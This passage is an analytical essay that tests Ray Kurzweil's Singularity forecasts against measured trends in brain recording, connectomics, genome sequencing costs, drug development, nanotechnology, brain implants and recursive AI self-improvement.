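Kurzweil, Modis and Korotayev have used largely the same dates to argue, respectively, for continuing acceleration, a peak that has already passed and a turning point in the near future. All three readings fit the first ten billion years equally well. They differ only at the last two or three milestones, where including or omitting the personal computer changes the answer. The dates support the modest claim that major novelties have come closer together over the long run, though selective memory may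 explain part of the pattern. To tell whether the pace is still rising, researchers would have to define what counts as a milestone before the events happened, or use something they can measure directly, such as population or the price of computing.

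## How computing, genetics, nanotechnology and AI are meant to converge

Kurzweil relies on three overlapping revolutions, in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, which he calls GNR, to extend human life and merge brains with machines. Cheaper computing alone would not do this, even if prices keep falling as fast as he expects. He uses "genetics" to mean biotechnology in general and "robotics" to mean chiefly AI of at least human level. Kurzweil (2006) wrote in *Reinventing humanity*, an article for *The Futurist*, that the three underpin the Singularity "both separately and in concert".

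### What each technology needs from the others

In Kurzweil's 2005 account, cheap computing would provide the hardware for human-level AI, and the software would come largely from studying the brain. Researchers would scan the brain in increasing detail, build mathematical models of its regions, and add the methods they discovered to existing AI techniques. Kurzweil wrote that the resolution of brain scans was doubling every year, and that researchers had already modelled about two dozen of the brain's several hundred regions.

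Engineers would use nanotechnology to build nanobots, robots about the size of blood cells, and send them through the brain's capillaries. The first ones would scan the brain from inside, which would help researchers finish their models of it. Later ones would connect living neurons to computers.

Advanced AI could also speed up nanotechnology by solving the remaining design problems of assemblers, machines that build products molecule by molecule. But nanotechnology could provide the computers and brain scans needed to create such an AI. Kurzweil expected nanotechnology to come first, by only a few years.

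Genetics has a different role, which is to extend people's lives. In his 2005 questions and answers, Kurzweil describes three "bridges" to a very long life. Following today's health advice keeps people alive until biotechnology matures, and biotechnology keeps them alive until nanotechnology and AI let them live indefinitely. If genetics failed, many people would die before the Singularity, but engineers could still build thinking machines.

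By 2024 Kurzweil had put AI first in the sequence. He set out this new order in an essay for *The Economist*, which the blogger Bownds (2024) reposted, with many reservations, in *How AI will transform physical world*. In his account, AI finds better materials for solar cells and batteries, which makes energy cheap. Cheap energy and robots then lower the cost of manufacturing, which keeps computing on its long-term trend. With enough computing power, scientists can simulate the human body and test medicines on the simulation.

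The table compares the dates Kurzweil gave in 2005 and 2006 with those in his 2024 book and a summary he wrote, *What Merging with AI Could Mean for Humanity*.

| Step | Date given in 2005–06 | Date given in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Biotechnology overcomes most diseases and greatly slows ageing | 2010s | 2029 to 2035 |
| Nanotechnology matures | 2020s, with the main breakthroughs about 2025 | 2030s |
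| AI reaches human level | 2029 | 2029 |
| Nanobots link brains to computers | About 2030 | Late 2030s |
| Singularity | 2045 | 2045 |

In 2005 Kurzweil also expected that $1,000 worth of computing power would match a human brain by about 2020, and that researchers would have good models of the whole brain by the mid-2020s. He has since pushed back his dates for biotechnology and nanotechnology by roughly a decade or more, but has not changed those for AI and the Singularity. In his timeline, nanotechnology now arrives after human-level AI, so it can no longer help create it.

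### Three meanings of "converge"

Kurzweil uses the idea of convergence in three ways, and each needs different evidence.

| Meaning | Where Kurzweil uses it | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Several trends happen at the same time | The 2024 book says that computing, biology and small-scale engineering "are continuing to accelerate simultaneously" | Data for each trend |
| Each trend provides something another needs | *Reinventing humanity* says that advances in AI and nanotechnology will help each other | Cases where progress in one field removed an obstacle in another |
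| The technologies become one system | The 2005 book predicts that there will be no distinction between human and machine | Working links between brains and computers |

Trends can happen together without helping each other. Charts of falling prices for solar cells and gene sequencing, for example, would not show that either had caused the other to improve. Fields can also help each other without merging, as when chemists use computers to design drugs.

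In his 2024 book, Kurzweil says AI will become an extension of people rather than a competitor, which depends on connecting people to computers. In 2005, he expected nanobots to start making that connection at about the time machines reached human level, so people could have kept up by enhancing themselves. On his 2024 dates, the connection would come most of a decade after human-level AI, and AI would keep improving in the meantime.

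### Whether other fields can grow like computing

Kurzweil connects the trends by claiming that once a field becomes an information technology, it improves exponentially, much as computing does. In a 2001 talk for the website Edge, he said that the raw materials in the clock, camera and tape recorder on the table were worth a few pennies, and that almost all their value came from the knowledge used to design them. He expected knowledge to make up practically 100% of the value of products by 2030. He has also applied the idea to meat, arguing that if factories grew animal muscle without animals, meat would follow the law of accelerating returns and become extremely cheap.

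But a product can consist almost entirely of information without getting cheaper to create. Computers made it almost free to copy and send a novel, for example, but for decades they did little to reduce the time an author needed to write one. The cost of writing falls as fast as the cost of computing only if machines can do the writing.

Kurzweil's own figures show that different fields improve at very different rates.

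| What improves | Kurzweil's figure | Time to double or halve |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power per dollar | Up 11,200-fold from 2005 to 2023 | 16 months |
| Cost of sequencing a human genome | Down 99.997% between the 2005 and 2024 books | About 15 months |
| Cost of solar cells per watt | Down 99.7% since 1975 | About 6 years |
| Length of the smallest working parts | Down about fourfold per decade | About 5 years |

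Sequencing kept pace with computing, but solar cells did not, even though most of them are also made from silicon. One reason is that a smaller transistor can still store or process a bit, so engineers can keep fitting more of them into the same space, whereas a smaller solar cell catches less light. Computing has gained enormously from miniaturisation because information can be stored in very little space, but a house, a meal or a solar panel has to be a certain size to be useful.

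The size of parts is also a poor measure of progress towards the nanotechnology Kurzweil needs. He noted in 2006 that electronics already had features smaller than 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre), the usual threshold for nanotechnology. But these structures could not assemble others like themselves, an ability he called an essential step. Parts could keep shrinking for decades without anyone working out how to make an assembler.

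### Reading a genome and changing a body

Genetics is Kurzweil's main example of a field that became an information technology. Fortune calls the Human Genome Project one of his favourite illustrations of exponential growth. The project set out to read the genome, and reading is the part of genetics most like computing. In *The new era of health + medicine as info-tech*, Kurzweil (2010) compares a gene to a line of code in a program. The lines work together, so someone who can read them all may still not understand what the program does. He called understanding the genome an "even more daunting process" than collecting it.

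Changing the body takes even longer. At a conference in 2003, James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, predicted that within fifty years drugs would let people eat as much as they wanted without gaining weight. Kurzweil objected that scientists had already done this in mice by blocking a gene that tells fat cells to store fat. He wrote in the 2005 book that drugs for people would be available in five to ten years. In 2010 he reported that the researchers were optimistic but still working on it in humans.

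Faster computers may not speed up drug development much. Suppose it takes four years to find a promising drug and six years to test it in people. If computers make the search a thousand times faster, it takes about a day and a half, but the testing still takes six years. The whole process becomes only 1.7 times as fast, and even faster computers would make almost no further difference.

Kurzweil cites Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine as a real example because the company, with help from AI, found the successful design in two days. US regulators authorised the vaccine about eleven months later, in December 2020. That was very fast for a vaccine, but testing and production still took far longer than design.

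Kurzweil predicts that simulations will eventually replace trials in people. Scientists would simulate groups of proteins, then cells, tissues, organs and finally the whole body. He concedes that making the larger simulations accurate will take "much more laboratory research". This is a serious difficulty because the slow experiments have to come first. Researchers can trust a simulated trial only after comparing many simulations with what happened to real patients.

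Econlib's *Ray Kurzweil on how AI will transform energy, manufacturing and medicine* raises a different objection, that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves drugs, would have to give up much of its control before digital trials could replace real ones. In the comments, a doctor replies that the FDA normally takes about ten months to approve a drug, or six for a priority one, and asks how doctors would choose a dose without the later trials. If those figures are right, a quicker review would save only months, while replacing the trials could save years. Regulators would have good reason to keep requiring real trials until the simulations had proved reliable.

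The claim that other fields will grow like computing is therefore true only of the parts of their work that computers can do. AI could greatly enlarge those parts by designing experiments and running them with robots, as well as analysing the results. But the rest of the convergence would then depend on AI, and some delays would remain, such as the time a patient's body takes to respond to a drug.

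### If every step is needed

When one step depends on another, a delay in either can delay the result. If all the steps are necessary, the result can't come before the last one is finished, however quickly the others improve.

The delay in nanotechnology has left no spare time in Kurzweil's revised schedule. He expects that when people first connect their brains to the cloud, the artificial part of their minds will have thousands of times the capacity of the biological part, and that by 2045 the gain will be many millions. Going from thousands to millions takes about ten doublings, or roughly thirteen years if computing per dollar doubles every sixteen months. Connecting in the early 2030s would leave enough time, but connecting in 2037 would leave only eight years, enough for six doublings, or a 64-fold gain. People could make up the difference by paying for more computing.

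Needing every step also lowers the chance of success. Suppose the merger requires human-level AI, working nanobots, a safe connection between nanobots and neurons, and enough cheap computing, and each has an 80% chance of arriving by 2045. If the four are independent, the chance that all arrive is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.41.

A forecaster could be confident about every step and still expect the whole plan to miss its date.

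The steps are probably not independent, since Kurzweil expects AI to help with the others. If each of the other three has a 95% chance with AI and a 20% chance without it, each still has an 80% chance overall, but the chance of getting all four rises to 69%. Alternative routes also improve the odds. A step with two independent routes, each with an 80% chance, fails only if both fail, so its chance of success is 96%.

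| How the four steps are related | Chance that all four arrive |
|---|---|
| Independent, with one route each | 41% |
| Independent, with a second route for one step | 49% |
| One route each, but AI makes the other three likelier | 69% |
| Independent, with a second route for every step | 85% |

These figures are illustrative. Every row assumes the same 80% chance for each route, but the highest result is more than double the lowest because the rows connect the steps differently. The dispute is about how the steps are connected, and Kurzweil's charts of individual trends cannot settle it because they do not show which technologies depend on the others.

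### Large language models as a substitute route

Large language models, such as GPT-4 and Gemini, are evidence that AI can advance without copying the methods of a scanned brain. Developers created them by training artificial neural networks on huge amounts of text. The networks took some early inspiration from neurons, but developers did not need a model of every brain region, let alone nanobots. In the 2024 book, Kurzweil credits AI's breakthroughs to better algorithms and the emergence of big data.

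This is good evidence that convergence can continue even if one of its parts fails. A critic could have argued correctly in 2005 that brain science would move too slowly and still have been wrong about AI. Kurzweil also allowed for other methods, since he described brain research as adding to AI's techniques rather than replacing them.

However, he then expected the right kind of machine partly for the wrong reason, because brain scanning, the trend he used to support his forecast, contributed little to building it. Cheap computing is the one trend that both routes needed, because training large models takes enormous amounts of computation.

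Other steps, such as using nanobots to link the brain to AI, may be harder to replace. Surgeons can already put electrodes in the brain, so nanobots are not the only possible link, but Kurzweil wants to connect the brain's upper layers without surgery. The Singularity requires some link if it means people merging with AI, but not if it only means technical progress too fast for unenhanced people to follow.

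### Forecasting several trends at once

Kurzweil warns against adding one future change to today's world "as if nothing else will change". His example is the fear that longer lives will lead to overpopulation and exhaust the world's resources. He replies that by then nanotechnology will let people make almost any product from cheap raw materials, so a larger population will have enough.

The warning is sensible for pessimists and optimists alike, but it requires the forecaster to predict several trends and how they affect one another. In this example, the reply holds only if cheap manufacturing arrives before longer lives strain resources. Kurzweil expected such manufacturing in the 2020s, and he now expects mature nanotechnology in the 2030s.

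A forecast that multiplies several trends together also multiplies their errors. Suppose the pace of medical progress depends on the product of computing power, the quality of simulations and the speed of laboratory work. If each estimate could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the result could be wrong by a factor of eight. Independent errors would partly cancel, but the typical error would still be a factor of about 3.3.

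Kurzweil compares technological progress to a gas, whose overall behaviour physicists can predict even though they cannot predict the path of any single molecule. But the convergence depends on only a handful of very different technologies. As with the replacement of computing paradigms, that is too few for delays to average out.

The order in which these technologies arrive also affects safety. Kurzweil expects nanobots to protect people from engineered viruses, AI to protect them from self-replicating nanobots, and a more intelligent AI to protect them from a hostile one. Each defence has to be ready when the danger appears. In 2005 he thought engineered viruses were already a threat, and he proposed a large government programme to develop treatments quickly until nanotechnology could provide a complete defence. His later date for nanotechnology means people would have to rely on such temporary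 measures for about ten years longer.

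## Whether brain science, genetics and nanotechnology have kept pace

In 2005 Kurzweil predicted a rate or a date for each technology he expected to grow alongside computing. His plan depends on most of them, so one slow trend can delay the rest. DNA sequencing has come close to the pace he predicted. Brain science, medicine and nanotechnology have fallen well behind, although AI has recently made brain mapping much cheaper.

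### Recording the living brain

In 2005, Kurzweil claimed that the spatial and temporal resolution of brain scans was doubling every year. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) collects related claims from his book, including that databases of brain scans and models were also doubling in size about once a year and that researchers' ability to model the brain followed closely behind their data.

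If the millionfold gain from twenty such doublings covers space and time together, a scanner in 2025 should have shown details 16 times smaller in each of three dimensions and captured them 256 times as often. Functional MRI, which tracks blood flow from outside the skull, typically resolved about 3 millimetres in 2005, and research scans now commonly resolve 1 or 2 millimetres. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) note in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* that such scans still cannot pick out individual neurons or single spikes, the brief electrical pulses neurons use to signal.

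Researchers can observe single neurons only by putting electrodes into the brain or watching it through a microscope. In *How advances in neural recording affect data analysis* (2011), Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording counted how many neurons experimenters had recorded at once with electrodes. *Statistical mechanics for networks of real neurons* (2024) reports that this number had grown exponentially for five decades, doubling every 7.4 ± 0.4 years.

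Later estimates show somewhat faster growth. According to *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), Stevenson has since revised his doubling time to six years, and a new survey of recordings made after 1990 gives 5.2 years. In the same survey, the doubling time is only 1.6 years for imaging, in which a microscope picks up light from molecules that glow when a neuron is active. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) estimates that data acquisition overall has grown about fivefold per decade since the 1980s.

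| Measure | Doubling time in years | Gain over 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil's rate for scanning resolution | 1 | 1,000,000-fold |
| Neurons recorded by imaging | 1.6 | 5,800-fold |
| Data acquisition overall | 4.3 | 25-fold |
| Neurons recorded with electrodes, later survey | 5.2 | 14-fold |
| Neurons recorded with electrodes, Stevenson and Kording | 7.4 | 6.5-fold |

Kurzweil's argument needs data on how whole brain regions work, so the number of neurons recorded matters at least as much as resolution, though he could reasonably object that a neuron count does not measure resolution. Imaging, the only method that comes near his pace, usually captures between 1 and 30 frames a second, too few to catch every spike. When Zanichelli and colleagues multiply the number of neurons by the sampling rate, they get roughly a hundredfold gain since 2008, a doubling every two and a half years.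 The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* describes a similar gain over 25 years, which would mean a doubling closer to every four years.

Nobody has recorded at least 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. The best results are about 80% of the brain in a larval zebrafish and half the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*, which has only about 300 neurons. In mice, researchers can follow about a million neurons, around 1% of the brain. *Large-scale neural recordings call for new insights to link brain and behavior* (2021) extrapolated the trends and projected that recording every neuron in a mouse brain was between two decades and a century away.

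### Mapping the wiring

A connectome is a complete map of the neurons in a nervous system and the connections between them. To make one, researchers preserve the brain after death, cut it into very thin slices, photograph these with an electron microscope and trace each neuron from slice to slice. The first connectome, of *C. elegans*, was published in 1986. Gerry Rubin, a biologist who was a student at the laboratory that made it, recalls in IBTimes Australia's *Scientists Complete Second Full Map Of Fruit Fly Brain* that the team bought a giant computer to do the tracing, realised after about two years that it was far too weak, and then traced the neurons by hand with coloured markers.

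In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published the connectome of an adult female fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons. A map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord followed in September 2026. According to WebWire's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience*, it contains 166,700 neurons, making it the largest connectome so far by number of neurons. AI did most of the tracing, and human experts corrected it.

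The record has therefore risen about 550-fold in forty years, doubling every 4.4 years. At that rate, researchers would map all 86 billion neurons of a human brain around 2110. But two data points are a weak basis for a trend, and costs have recently fallen quickly. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that each neuron in the worm's connectome cost $16,500 in today's money, compared with about $100 in recent zebrafish projects.

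Most of the remaining cost has been human labour. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate that, for a mouse connectome of 70 million neurons, imaging would cost $200–300 million and checking the tracing by hand would cost another $7–21 billion. The newest AI methods make at most a tenth as many errors of the most important kinds, which brings the cost of checking down to about that of imaging. If this holds for a whole mouse brain, the total would fall to around half a billion dollars. One of Kurzweil's trends has thus removed an obstacle in another, although in 2005 he expected brain science to help produce advanced AI, and so far AI has done more to help brain science.

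The largest detailed maps of mammal brains so far cover about a cubic millimetre. The mouse map contains some 120,000 neurons and 523 million connections. The human map contains about 16,000 neurons, of which researchers have fully checked 104.

### From a map to a working model

Kurzweil called his forecast of whole-brain models by the mid-2020s "conservative". Work on the fruit fly shows how far researchers have got with the best data available. According to Asterisk's *We can, must, and will simulate nematode brains*, Philip Shiu activated the sugar-sensing neurons in a simulation based on the FlyWire map, and the simulation correctly predicted activity in the neurons that extend the fly's proboscis. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) goes further by using a model built on the fly's wiring to control a whole body's movement.

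Other demonstrations are less impressive than they sound. Days after the male fly's connectome came out, the developer Alex Wormuth connected a simulation of it to the video game *Doom*. But ilsoftware.it's *La mappa del cervello di una mosca ora fa girare DOOM* explains that the developers chose which neurons would move the player and fire the gun. The map also leaves out much of what makes a brain work, including each cell's electrical properties and the behaviour of its chemical signals.

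Even a finished map of the wiring is less certain than it looks. *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome* (2026) compares nine versions of the circuit that tracks which way a fly is facing. Four came from different flies. The other five kept the fly the same and changed one step in the reconstruction, such as the software that detects connections. The versions had 409 to 434 neurons but 15,440 to 28,942 connections. Changing the method made about as much difference as changing the fly, and it was enough to break trained models of the circuit.

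Whole-brain models of mice and humans are still early attempts to show that such models might be possible. Engineers have run simulations approaching the size of a human brain on large clusters of graphics processors, but with greatly simplified neurons and without a human wiring map to copy. Kurzweil's forecast for the mid-2020s was therefore far off. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* identifies the shortage of good experimental data, not computing power, as the main barrier, and expects models of animals with fewer than a million neurons to be possible within the decade.

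The field is also very small. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. Kurzweil's feedback loop depends on success attracting money. Every faster chip had a ready market, but a partial model of a fly has few buyers.

### The complexity brake

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves had predicted trouble of this kind. In *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), they accept that computers will become powerful enough for human-level AI but doubt that the software will be ready by 2045. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* (2015) sets out their reasoning. People could get the software by understanding the brain scientifically, by copying a brain in detail, or by inventing something equivalent from scratch, and Allen and Greaves consider all three unlikely by then.

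Their main reason is what they call the complexity brake. As scientists go deeper into a natural system, they need more specialised knowledge to describe it and have to keep extending their theories. In a passage reproduced in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they say a closer look at the brain reveals ever more variation among neurons, so its structure gets harder to understand as knowledge grows. Progress also depends on discoveries that nobody can schedule, such as long-term potentiation, a lasting increase in the strength of a connection between neurons, which changed how scientists thought about memory.

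Kurzweil replied the same month in *Don't Underestimate the Singularity* (2011). He argued that Allen and Greaves had confused the complexity of the finished brain with the complexity of its design. The design has to fit in the genome, which he estimated at about 50 million bytes after removing repetition, with perhaps half of that for the brain. If every circuit had its own design, the genome would need to be millions of times larger. The brain must therefore repeat a limited number of patterns, as the cerebellum repeats a small circuit billions of times.

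Kurzweil had made this argument before, in Edge's *One Half an Argument*. There he reduced the genome's information content from 800 million bytes to 23 million and estimated that the brain's wiring holds a million times more. He argued that the genome specifies processes that start with random connections and then organise themselves. The genome's exact size hardly matters to the argument, since the brain's wiring holds far more information on any of his figures.

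The reply shows that the brain's design can be short, but it can still be very hard to understand. The genome works only inside a living cell, where each gene's effects depend on how proteins fold and how cells respond to one another. Kurzweil accepts that nobody can work out the brain from the genome alone and that researchers must study the brain itself. But the brain they study is the finished structure, with all the wiring that growth and experience have added.

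Studies since 2011 have partly quantified the complexity brake. Researchers now train models to predict how neurons in an animal's visual system will respond to pictures. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* combines ten such studies and finds that accuracy rises by roughly the same amount each time the data grows by a given factor, so exponential growth in recordings would bring only linear growth in accuracy. It also estimates how much recording a model needs to account for 80% of the predictable variation in a neuron's responses. In monkeys, a model needs about 3 hours for the first visual area of the cortex and 26 hours for V4, a later area where the processing is more elaborate. These figures cover mainly still images and only a few areas, but they fit what Allen and Greaves expected.

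Allen and Greaves were much less successful at predicting AI. They wrote that without a deep scientific understanding of cognition, "we can't create the software that could spark the singularity". Developers have since created large language models without that understanding, so people can apparently build complicated, capable systems long before they can explain them. The success of these models also supports part of Kurzweil's reply. The program that trains a large network is short compared with the network it produces, so a simple program can create such a system.

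### The price of a genome

In *Kurzweil, Ray*, an interview from around the time of the 2005 book, Kurzweil said that the cost of sequencing one base pair, a single "letter" of DNA, had halved every year, from ten dollars in 1990 to a penny. These prices imply a slower rate of about one halving every eighteen months, because a thousandfold fall over fifteen years is about ten halvings.

He also contrasted HIV, which he said took 14 or 15 years to sequence, with the SARS virus, which took 31 days. The comparison exaggerates the change, because researchers isolated HIV in 1983 and published its sequence in 1985.

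From 2001 to 2022, the US National Human Genome Research Institute tracked the cost of sequencing a human genome at the centres it funded, including labour, equipment and materials.

| Period | Cost at start | Cost at end | Halving time in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2001 to October 2007 | $95 million | $7.1 million | 20 |
| October 2007 to October 2011 | $7.1 million | $7,700 | 5 |
| October 2011 to October 2014 | $7,700 | $5,700 | 83 |
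| October 2014 to May 2022 | $5,700 | $525 | 26 |

Over the whole period, the cost of sequencing a genome halved every 14 months, much faster than the two years of Moore's law and close to Kurzweil's figure of one year. But more than half of the halvings came in four years, when laboratories switched to machines that read millions of DNA fragments at once. The price hardly moved for the next three years, then fell slightly more slowly than Moore's law. A forecaster who extended the four-year trend from 2011 would have expected a genome to cost less than a dollar within six years.

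Sequencing is Kurzweil's clearest success among the trends outside computing. Prices have continued to fall since 2022, and in February 2025 the American company Ultima Genomics advertised a genome for $80. That price covers mainly the materials, so it is not directly comparable with the institute's $525. Still, if the cost had halved every year from 2001, it would have reached about $57 in May 2022, and the industry was approaching that level less than three years later.

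### Drugs and length of life

Cheaper sequencing has not made drugs cheaper to develop. In *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency*, Jack Scannell and colleagues (2012) counted how many new drugs US regulators approved for each billion dollars that companies spent on research. Adjusted for inflation, the number had halved about every nine years since 1950, an 80-fold fall. They named the pattern Eroom's law, after Moore's law, with "Moore" spelled backwards.

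Drug research's output per dollar fell even as its tools improved. Scannell and colleagues note that DNA sequencing had become more than a billion times faster since the 1970s, and that one chemist could make about 800 times as many candidate molecules in a year as before. They suggest several reasons for the decline. A new drug has to improve on the good ones that already exist, many of which are now cheap. Regulators demand more evidence after each safety scandal. Companies may also have put too much faith in screening huge numbers of molecules against a single target, when the body's response involves many.

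The fall in drug approvals per dollar appears to have stopped. In *Breaking Eroom's Law* (2020), Michael Ringel, Scannell and colleagues found that the figure had risen modestly since about 2010, which they partly credited to better genetic information about which targets matter. This is encouraging for Kurzweil, but the rise is far slower than a halving of costs every year or two, and far short of the victory over most major diseases that he had forecast for the 2010s.

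Kurzweil now expects that, starting in the early 2030s, medicine will add more than a year to people's remaining life expectancy every year, which supporters call longevity escape velocity. The current gain is much smaller. World life expectancy at birth was 73.3 years in 2024, according to the United Nations, up 8.4 years since 1995, or about three and a half months per year. Much of that increase came from fewer deaths among children and from the treatment of HIV in poorer countries. In the United States, life expectancy rose by only about a year between 2005 and 2023.

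The required change is easier to see in death rates. Among adults, the risk of dying within a year roughly doubles with every eight years of age. For medical progress to cancel the effect of growing a year older, the death rate at every age would have to fall each year by

1 − 2^(−1/8) = 8.3%.

A 60-year-old with a 1% risk of dying within a year would then face the same risk at 61, 62 and every later age, and could expect to live about another hundred years. *Temporal Trends in Mortality in the United States, 1969–2013* (Jiemin Ma and colleagues, 2015) found that the death rate, adjusted for the ageing of the population, fell by 43% over those 44 years. That is 1.3% a year, so the death rate would have to fall more than six times as fast.

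Recent data from the healthiest countries show no sign of such a change. *Implausibility of radical life extension in humans in the twenty-first century* (Olshansky et al., 2024) found that gains in life expectancy had generally slowed since 1990 in the places where people live longest. Kurzweil expects AI and treatments for ageing itself to reverse this slowdown, and past trends cannot rule that out. But because the gains have slowed, his argument for escape velocity depends on treatments that do not yet exist.

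### Machines built from molecules

Kurzweil forecast that in the 2020s tabletop devices would cheaply make "just about anything". He also expected nanobots to destroy germs and correct errors in DNA. He cites a design by the nanotechnology theorist Rob Freitas that would replace some of a person's red blood cells and let the person sit at the bottom of a pool for four hours without breathing.

These ideas go back to K. Eric Drexler, an engineer who proposed molecular assemblers in *Engines of Creation* (1986). Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, argued in 2001 that they could not work because an assembler's "fingers" would be too fat to fit around a single atom and too sticky to let go of it. Drexler answered that his design needed no such fingers and that cells already contain molecular machines, such as the ribosome, which builds proteins. When they debated in *Chemical & Engineering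 News* in 2003, Smalley replied that biological machines work in water and can make only a limited range of materials. The debate did not settle the question, and nobody has since built a general-purpose assembler.

Chemists have built much simpler machines. In 2017 a group led by David Leigh at the University of Manchester made a molecule with a movable arm that could assemble four different products, depending on the chemical instructions it received. Biologists can fold DNA into containers that open on contact with a particular kind of cell, and such devices have slowed tumour growth in mice. Both are nanotechnology, but neither can copy itself or make a household object.

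The most capable tiny robots are far larger. In December 2025 teams from the universities of Pennsylvania and Michigan described programmable robots measuring about 200 by 300 by 50 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre). Each carries a computer, senses temperature, swims on its own and costs about a penny to make. Each robot has some 30,000 times the volume of a red blood cell and could not enter a capillary. It also runs on light, which would be hard to supply deep inside a brain.

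Such a robot would have to become nearly 40 times shorter to match a red blood cell. Kurzweil says working parts shrink about fourfold per decade. At that rate, the robot would reach that size in the early 2050s, well after his revised date for brain nanobots. Brain nanobots would also need power, navigation and a safe way to communicate with neurons.

### Brain implants

Surgical implants, the existing alternative to nanobots, have progressed steadily. *Silicon Valley new focus on brain computer interface* traces them from electrodes in monkeys in the 1950s to cochlear implants, which restore hearing and reached patients in the 1980s, and later to robot arms that people control by thought. Around a million people have now received cochlear implants.

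Implants that read complex signals from the brain remain experimental. In 2024 a team at the University of California, Davis, reported that a man who had largely lost his speech to motor neurone disease could communicate through 256 electrodes. The system turned his attempts to speak into text with up to 97.5% accuracy, at about 32 words a minute, roughly a fifth of the speed of ordinary conversation. Neuralink, Elon Musk's company, makes an implant with 1,024 electrodes on flexible threads, mainly to let paralysed people control a computer. Twelve people had received it by September 2025.

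In the 2024 book, Kurzweil predicts that within a decade simple brain–computer interfaces will affect daily life much as smartphones do. They may do so for patients who cannot speak or move, but healthy people have little reason to accept brain surgery for something they can do with their fingers. To sell as widely as smartphones, the interfaces would need a much safer procedure or a much greater benefit. The American company Synchron avoids opening the skull by passing its device through a blood vessel, but the device has fewer electrodes and picks up a weaker signal.

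Connecting the upper layers of the cortex to the cloud is a much larger task. The human cortex has about 16 billion neurons, and going from 1,024 channels to one for each neuron would take 24 doublings, or about 125 years at the faster of the two measured rates for electrodes and 177 years at the slower. A useful connection would surely need far fewer channels, but even a million would take ten doublings, or more than fifty years at the faster rate. Engineers could also find a better method, as they did for sequencing.

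The table compares these forecasts with the record so far.

| Trend | Forecast pace | Measured pace |
|---|---|---|
| Brain recording | Resolution doubles every year | Neurons recorded double every 5–7 years with electrodes and every 1.6 years with imaging |
| Brain models | Whole human brain by the mid-2020s | Partial models of worms and flies |
| Cost of sequencing | Halves every year | Halved every 14 months from 2001 to 2022 |
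| Drug development | Most major diseases overcome in the 2010s | Approvals per dollar halved every 9 years until about 2010, then rose modestly |
| Life expectancy | More than a year per year from the early 2030s | About 0.3 years per year worldwide from 1995 to 2024 |
| Nanotechnology | Tabletop molecular manufacturing in the 2020s | No general-purpose assembler |
| Brain–computer links | Nanobots connect brains to the cloud in the late 2030s | Surgical implants with up to about 1,000 electrodes in a small number of patients |

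## Machines that improve machines, and the effect on the economy

Human researchers cannot keep technological change accelerating indefinitely, because their number cannot go on doubling every decade, as it has in the chip industry, and because people think at a fixed speed. In the 2005 book, Kurzweil asks whether humans will reach a point where they cannot think fast enough to keep up, and answers, "For unenhanced humans, clearly so." He relies on machine intelligence to take over the research. If brain-computer links arrive late, machines will have to take over before anyone has merged with them.

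### Good's loop and Kurzweil's thousand scientists

Good called his ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make", since it could design its own successors. (He added that the machine would have to be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control, a condition missing from Kurzweil's quotation of the passage.)

The argument shows that such machines could take over design, but not how much better each new machine would be or how long it would take to build. If each machine needed ten years to design a successor that was 1% better, progress would be too slow to call an explosion.

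To convey the pace, Kurzweil imagines 1,000 scientists, each 1,000 times more intelligent than today's and thinking 1,000 times faster, because their brains are mostly non-biological. A calendar year would be like a millennium for them. They would use some of that time to make themselves even more intelligent and faster, and the process would repeat.

Speed alone would add less than one might expect. A thousand scientists working a thousand times faster would do a million years of research in one year, but UNESCO counted almost nine million researchers worldwide in 2018. Speed would give Kurzweil's scientists one real advantage, since each could follow a single line of thought for the equivalent of a thousand years. But *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (Walsh, 2016), adapting an idea of Vinge's, argues that a dog that thought faster would still be unlikely to play chess. Most of the effect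 has to come from the scientists' greater intelligence, and Kurzweil does not say what "1,000 times more intelligent" means.

### When the loop speeds up

Suppose that AI systems do all the research on AI, and that a system twice as capable does research twice as fast. Better systems speed up progress, but further progress gets harder as the easiest ideas run out. If each doubling of capability needs twice as much research as the one before, the two effects cancel and every doubling takes the same time. If it needs less than twice as much, each doubling takes less time than the last. The boundary between these two cases corresponds to an exponent of 1 in the growth equation.

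The table assumes that the first doubling takes 12 months.

| Research needed, compared with the previous doubling | Fifth doubling, in months | Tenth doubling, in months | Time for all ten, in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 3.8 | 0.9 | 3.8 |
| 2 times | 12 | 12 | 10 |
| 2.5 times | 29 | 89 | 33 |

In the top row, an unlimited number of doublings would fit into four years, so some physical or practical limit would have to stop the process. In the bottom row, machines keep improving themselves but progress slows down.

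Falling research productivity does not rule out an explosion. In the chip industry, each doubling of density needed only about 15% more research than the one before. Growth did not speed up, because people did the research, and the number of engineers does not double whenever chip density does. If chips had done the research, and doubling their density had doubled the amount of research done, growth would have accelerated rapidly. The research needed would have had to rise by 100% with each doubling to cancel that feedback.

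That last assumption is a large one, because doubling the transistors on a chip does not double the research a machine can do, and engineers also need factories to make the next chip. But the calculation shows why replacing human researchers matters so much, and why evidence about past technologies can't settle what would happen once machines had replaced them.

### Whether better minds design much better ones

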